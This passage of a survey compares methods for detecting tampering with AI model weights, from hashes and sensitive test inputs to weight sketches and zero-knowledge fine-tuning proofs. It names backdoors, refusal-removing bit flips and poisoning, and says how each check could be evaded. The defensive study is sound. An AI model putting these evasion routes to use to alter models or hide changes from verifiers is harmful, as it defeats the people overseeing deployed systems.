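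*FATCAT* suggests hashing while the model is idle, or hashing only the layers that matter most for safety, such as those involved in refusals. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier system, HASHTAG, that also hashes selected layers. Hashing only some layers is another partial check, and an attacker who knows which layers it covers can change parameters elsewhere.

RADAR, another system on their list, uses checksums over groups of parameters. A checksum can cover the whole model and still be weak. A plain sum of the parameters, for example, would miss changes that cancel out, as with E-PDP. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) argues that a fast, non-cryptographic hash is enough against bit flips, because they change so few bits. Although the paper is about intermediate values that a server saves for reuse, its argument could apply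 to parameters too. The argument is convincing for accidental faults, but an attacker who can choose among many possible flips might find a combination that leaves a weak hash unchanged.

#### Testing the computation

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks the parameters through their effect on the model's output. The server stores the model's exact numerical output for a fixed test text. After each user's request, it runs the model on that text again and compares the outputs before releasing the answer. A changed parameter usually alters the output slightly, even if the model would still choose the same word.

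The researchers flipped single random bits in ten models, 500,000 times in each. With a test text of 200 tokens, the check detected 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips and added 1% to 7.7% to the running time. The paper's summary gives the detection rate as more than 94%, which is true of the average but not of five of the ten models. A text of 1,000 tokens raised the detection rate to between 96.8% and 99.9%, but also raised the added running time to between 3.5% and 28.9%. The check also detected every PrisonBreak attack they tried on a Llama model, using 5 to 25 flips.

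Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a parameter. Tahmasivand and colleagues call these flips safe because they had no meaningful effect on perplexity. But perplexity is an average over a whole text, so a change that affects only one answer might hardly alter it. A fault in a mixture-of-experts model also wouldn't affect perplexity if the faulty expert processed none of the test text. All ten models in the experiment use every layer for every token, so the results don't show how many faults would go unnoticed this way.

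#### Checking every read

Qi and colleagues propose SILK, a stronger check for chips that run quantized models. It hides a short check value in the lowest bits of every 256 bytes of 4-bit parameters. Each value depends on a secret key and on the parameters that come before, so an attacker can't compute a valid one or move parameters to another position. The chip tests these values each time it reads the parameters. It also checks a longer tag for every 8 kilobytes and holds back its results until all the data used to compute them has passed. The estimated chance that an attacker gets a false result past these checks before the chip locks the key is about 1 in $2^{122}$.

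In hardware simulations with a model of half a billion parameters, the checks increased the time needed to read all the weights by 0.41%, compared with 1.95% for a design that stores its check values separately. At four times the reading speed, the increase was 1.07%. Hiding the check values in the parameters raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average.

| Protection | What it checks | Main weakness | Cost |
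|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | All data, on every read | Three or more flips in 16 bytes | 6.25% of memory |
| Full hash once a minute | All parameters | Changes between checks | Under 0.3% of GPU time for 14 GB (estimate) |
| Hashes of selected layers | Part of the model | Changes in other layers | Depends on the share hashed |
| Tahmasivand and colleagues | Parameters that the test text uses | Misses 0.2% to 8.9% of single random flips | 1% to 7.7% of running time |
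| Qi and colleagues | All parameters, on every read | Needs a new chip design | 0.41% to 1.07% of reading time |

SILK would require manufacturers to build the checks into their chips. In the simulations, the added circuits and memory took up about a quarter of the small accelerator's area. Each device also has its own key, so the hidden check values make its copy of the model differ from every other copy and from the published file. The owner can therefore compare the model with the published hash only before adding the check values, and then has to trust the program that adds them.

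## Can a small change be detected without comparing every byte?

Some verifiers can't rely on exact comparison. A customer of a remote service can't hash the weights, and a company that lets a contractor fine-tune its model expects the hash to change. Researchers have tried using test inputs whose outputs shift when the weights change slightly, numerical summaries of the weights, and proofs that the weights changed only within certain limits.

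### Inputs that react to small changes

A customer who still has the original model can compare its outputs with the remote model's. Ordinary inputs make poor tests because a backdoored model usually gives the correct outputs for them. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) therefore uses inputs designed to make the model's outputs as sensitive as possible to changes in its parameters.

Let $f_i(W, x)$ be output $i$ of a network with parameters $W$ and input $x$. If someone changes the parameters by a small amount $\Delta W$, the output changes by about

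$$f_i(W + \Delta W, x) - f_i(W, x) \approx \nabla_W f_i(W, x) \cdot \Delta W.$$

The customer doesn't know $\Delta W$, but can look for an input that makes the gradient large, by maximising

$$S(x) = \sum_i \lVert \nabla_W f_i(W, x) \rVert^2.$$

The search starts from an ordinary picture and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase $S$. It keeps the picture close to the original so that the provider won't recognise the test. The customer saves a few of these "sensitive samples" with the correct answers and later sends the samples to the remote model.

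Suppose the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient with respect to the weights is $(x_1, x_2)$. Raising $w_2$ by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3 when the input is $(1, 3)$, but has no effect when the input is $(1, 0)$. Similarly, when a neuron inside a network outputs zero, changing the weights that multiply its output has no effect. He and colleagues therefore select samples that together activate as many neurons as possible.

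*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, a later paper by the same three researchers, tested the method on four kinds of tampering with image classifiers. A change counted as detected if it altered the top answer to at least one sample.

| Tampering | Missed with 1 sample | Missed with 3 samples | Missed with 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face-recognition network | 5.93% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
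| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misread as a 100 km/h limit | 2.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Parameters cut from 32 bits to 8 | 48.93% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

Three samples were enough to detect the first three kinds more than 99.95% of the time, and eight were enough for the fourth. Ordinary pictures also work, but the customer needs many more of them. To miss the 100 km/h attack only once in 100 million trials, the customer needs three sensitive samples or 309 ordinary pictures.

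However, all four kinds of tampering change many parameters. He and colleagues also calculated the gradient only for the last layer, because they reasoned that every existing attack has to change it. In the 2018 paper, they also tested fewer changes by adding random noise to some of the weights of a single-layer network. They detected the change more than 95% of the time when it affected 1% of the weights, and the smallest share they tried was 0.1%. The 25 bit flips that can remove a language model's refusals would affect only one parameter in 320 million in a model with 8 billion.

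The samples can also miss changes entirely. In one example from the 2018 paper, ten samples activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer of the face-recognition network. An attacker could change any weight that carries a signal from the other 800 without affecting any test answer, and a backdoor could use those neurons if its trigger activated them. An attacker who knew the samples could make even more changes undetected. For a given output, each sample places one linear constraint on changes to the last-layer weights, so with ten samples there is always a way to change 11 of these weights and leave every test answer exactly the same.

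### What if the provider recognises the test?

A provider that recognises the test samples can run only those on the original model. The tests would then pass no matter how the provider had changed the model that everyone else uses. Making the samples look natural reduces this risk, but the provider may still notice them if a customer keeps sending the same few pictures.

He and colleagues tested a weaker form of evasion, in which the attacker does not have the customer's samples but generates other sensitive samples and trains the altered model on them. The extra training moved the model further from the original, so the chance that one of the customer's samples missed the stop-sign attack fell from 12.3% to 4.8%.

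The detection rate also depends on how much of the model's output the customer sees. For the 8-bit model in the 2018 paper, two samples detected the change 85% of the time when the customer saw only the top label. When the customer saw the top probability rounded to two decimal places, the rate was 70%, because most of these probabilities rounded to 100%. When the customer saw the top three labels, one sample detected the change every time.

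He and colleagues guarantee no false alarms, because an unaltered network always gives the same output for the same input. This doesn't hold for language models on busy servers, whose outputs vary slightly depending on which other requests the server processes at the same time.

### Extending the idea to language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones, known as log probabilities. These vary between identical requests, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, average them. They send the prompt "x" several times, ask for one token of output and average the log probability of each candidate token. Later they repeat this and measure how much the averages have changed. To judge whether the difference is more than chance, they shuffle the responses between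 the two periods many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the one they measured.

In a test on 290 altered versions of five models with up to 8 billion parameters, an altered model showed a larger difference than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, checking a service every hour for a year would cost 14 cents. Changes made with low-rank adapters (LoRA) were harder to detect. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the parameters only about 1/3,000 as far as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

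Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without them by using "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. At temperature $\tau$, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token, a token with score $z_i$ has probability

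$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

At a very low temperature, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, so a small change in the scores rarely affects the answer. But if two tokens are tied for the highest score, each appears half the time. If a change to the parameters then raises one of the two scores by 0.01, that token's probability rises only to 50.25% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the customer almost always sees the same answer instead of seeing each about equally often.

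Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs, prompts for which two output tokens are about equally likely, for 78% of 131 commercial services. Their test requests three answers to each of five such prompts. A single prompt would cause many false alarms, because its three answers would all be the same about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed. In tests on nine models, this method did almost as well as methods that use log probabilities. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for another method that also uses only the output tokens and did slightly worse.

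Both methods have flagged changes in real services. The log-probability method found 37 suspected changes at 189 services in just over four months, but no provider confirmed any of them. Border inputs revealed eight lasting changes at 53 services in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model.

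The experiments are good evidence that the methods detect replaced or retrained models, but none of them tested a change to only a few deliberately chosen weights. Fine-tuning changes most parameters slightly. The test that changed the fewest parameters removed about one weight in a million, which is still more than 7,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The theory behind border inputs shows that almost every direction of change breaks a tie, so a random change does so with probability one. But an attacker can choose one of the exceptions, such as a change that affects the model only when a trigger is present.

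ESF, a 2025 method that Chauvin and colleagues describe briefly, is closer to the original sensitive samples. It selects prompts by analysing the values that enter the model's last layer, so the customer needs the original weights.

Providers could also recognise these tests, and a prompt of just the letter "x" is much easier to spot than a slightly altered photograph. The 2025 paper mentions that a provider could store the old log probabilities and return them for such prompts, but argues that this could cause inconsistencies elsewhere and that getting caught would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A provider can also make the tests more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter.

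A positive result from any of these methods shows only that something has changed. The cause may be tampering, a legitimate update or new server hardware.

### Sketches of the weights

A verifier who can read the weights can also check for a fragile watermark, a hidden mark in the parameters that breaks when someone alters them. The check values that SILK hides in the lowest bits work similarly. Alternatively, the verifier can use a sketch, a much shorter list of numbers computed from all the weights. Unlike a hash, a sketch changes only slightly when the weights change slightly, so the verifier can ignore differences small enough to come from rounding.

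*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses sketches to record a training run. After every step, the software multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed matrix $Q$, whose columns are random unit vectors at right angles to each other. If $Q$ has $l$ columns, each row of $\theta$ shrinks to $l$ numbers.

Suppose a row has four weights and $Q$ has the single column $(0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5)$. Raising the second weight by 0.2 raises the sketch by 0.14. An attacker could hide this by lowering the third weight by 0.28, which lowers the sketch by 0.14. Changing only one weight always changes this sketch, so the attacker has to change at least two. Liu and Sharma prove that, in exact arithmetic, any change that leaves a row's sketch the same must alter at least $l + 1$ of its weights.

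If a sketch keeps 41 numbers for each row of 4,096 weights, changes to 25 weights cannot cancel out, wherever they are. A sketch is therefore good at detecting the few isolated changes that a sampled check would almost certainly miss, as long as their effect exceeds the rounding tolerance. But computing the sketch requires reading every weight.

An attacker who knows $Q$ can avoid detection by adding changes that cancel. In this example, 42 altered weights are enough, and they can occupy 84 adjacent bytes of a 16-bit model. Random sums over exact data avoid this problem because the verifier picks the multipliers after the tampering. Here, the attacker can read $Q$ from the training record.

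As a second check, the protocol repeats a random sample of the training steps, 1% in the main tests. It compares the resulting sketch, the optimiser's internal state (running values used to compute updates) and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded ones. If 42 of 100 million weights are wrong and the sketch doesn't reveal them, the proof guarantees only a 1 in 240 million chance of detecting them in that step.

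#### Random and deliberate corruption

In experiments on a model with 100 million parameters, Liu and Sharma first made random changes throughout the model, and the sketch detected them almost every time. When they confined random changes to particular parts of the network, the sketch missed some, but only ones that barely affected the output for six test inputs. With so few inputs, the experiment gives little evidence about whether the sketch would detect a backdoor that needs a specific trigger.

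They also tested changes chosen by an adversary who knows $Q$. The attack trained the model to change its predictions on one set of short texts and keep them the same on another. It penalised changes to the sketch and removed the part of each update that would alter it. The sketch still detected every altered model in the published results. This is surprising because in exact arithmetic such updates would leave the sketch unchanged. Rounding errors may explain the detections, in which case a more careful attacker might avoid being detected.

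Liu and Sharma's tests detected altered training data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier studies found harmful. But the researchers spread the alterations evenly over the run, which gives a check that repeats randomly chosen steps many chances to find one. Repeating 1% of steps would catch at least one of 250 poisoned documents 92% of the time if each were in a different step, but only 1% of the time if all were in the same step. Poisoning concentrated this way might be less effective, though.

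The protocol increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2 billion parameters. Liu and Sharma also gave an AI agent eight hours to forge a record, but it failed. They call this test a minimal exercise rather than a security audit.

### Proofs that only permitted changes were made

A company that outsources fine-tuning may want to allow some changes and forbid others. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes having the contractor prove that the new model differs from the original only within agreed limits. The contractor publishes commitments to the original weights $W_0$ and the new weights $W^*$. These commitments fix the weights' values without revealing them. The contractor then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the difference $\Delta = W^* - W_0$ meets the limits, without revealing anything else about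 the weights.

The simplest limit allows at most $k$ parameters to change. The contractor commits to a list of changes $\Delta'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The verifier then picks a random multiplier for every parameter, giving a vector $r$, and checks that

$$r \cdot W^* - r \cdot W_0 = r \cdot \Delta'.$$

If the contractor has left any change off the list, the two sides match with probability $1/q$, where $q$ is the number of possible values for each multiplier. The argument is the same as for random sums over stored blocks.

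Another limit restricts the rank of a matrix of changes. A matrix of rank one is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and one of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such products, which is the form that LoRA updates take. To check the rank, the contractor turns the matrix into a polynomial with its entries as coefficients. For example, the matrix with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$ becomes

$$1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY = (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y).$$

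Because the matrix has rank one, it can be written as the product of two factors. The contractor commits to these factors, and the verifier checks the equation at a random point, where two different polynomials are very unlikely to agree. However, an honest contractor may fail this test if they add a LoRA update to the original weights and round the result to 16 bits, because the difference between the stored models will usually no longer have low rank.

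The last limit is on the norm, or size, of the change $\Delta$. The contractor adds up the entries of $\Delta$ with random plus and minus signs, repeats this many times, and proves to the verifier that every sum is below a threshold, without revealing the entries or the sums. At the error rate that Shang and Chen quote, the threshold from their formula is about seven times the permitted norm. If only one parameter has changed, every sum equals plus or minus that change. With their limit of 0.05, one parameter could therefore change by about 0.35 and always pass the test. This contradicts their statement that the test almost never accepts a norm more than 10% over the limit.

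There is also a mistake in the argument for this test. The limit is on the spectral norm, the most that the change can stretch an input of length one, but the random sums measure the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, the Frobenius norm can be 64 times as large as the spectral norm, so the test could reject a legitimate update that is within the limit.

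Shang and Chen report that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, creating the proof took 8.2 minutes, checking it took 0.31 seconds, and the proof was 3.8 megabytes.

#### Why a permitted change can still do harm

One example of a sparse limit allows 100 changed parameters in each part of the model, such as a weight matrix. PrisonBreak removed refusals by changing at most 25 parameters in the whole model. A contractor could make those changes and truthfully prove that they are within the limit. Limiting the rank of the changes may not help, because a change to a single weight has rank one.

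Shang and Chen argue that malicious changes usually have a larger norm, a higher rank or more altered parameters than ordinary fine-tuning. The number of altered parameters is not a reliable sign, though, because the one-bit backdoors in image classifiers each change only one. A norm limit would stop the most extreme bit flips, such as one that turns 0.5 into 32,768. But Shang and Chen accept that a model within all the limits can still behave harmfully, and they recommend testing its behaviour as well.

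The strictest policy forbids any change in some layers, which rules out tampering there. But the proof covers only the model the contractor committed to, and a server could run a different one.

The table compares the methods by what the verifier needs and what can escape.

| Method | What the verifier must hold | Small changes that can escape | Proved or measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples (He and colleagues) | Test inputs and correct answers, made with the original model | Weights from neurons that no sample activates, or any change if the provider recognises the samples | Measured, on attacks that change many parameters |
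| Log probabilities and border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | Earlier answers from the same service | Changes that do not affect the test prompts, or any change if the provider recognises them | Measured, with a theory that covers almost every direction of change but not chosen exceptions |
| Sketches (Liu and Sharma) | The final weights, the starting state and the training record | Changes to more than $l$ weights in a row that cancel out, or changes too small to exceed the tolerance | Minimum number of hidden changes proved; resistance to attackers who know $Q$ measured |
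| Proofs of limited change (Shang and Chen) | Commitments to both models, the agreed limits and the proof | Any harmful change within the limits | Proved for sparsity and rank; the argument for the norm has errors |
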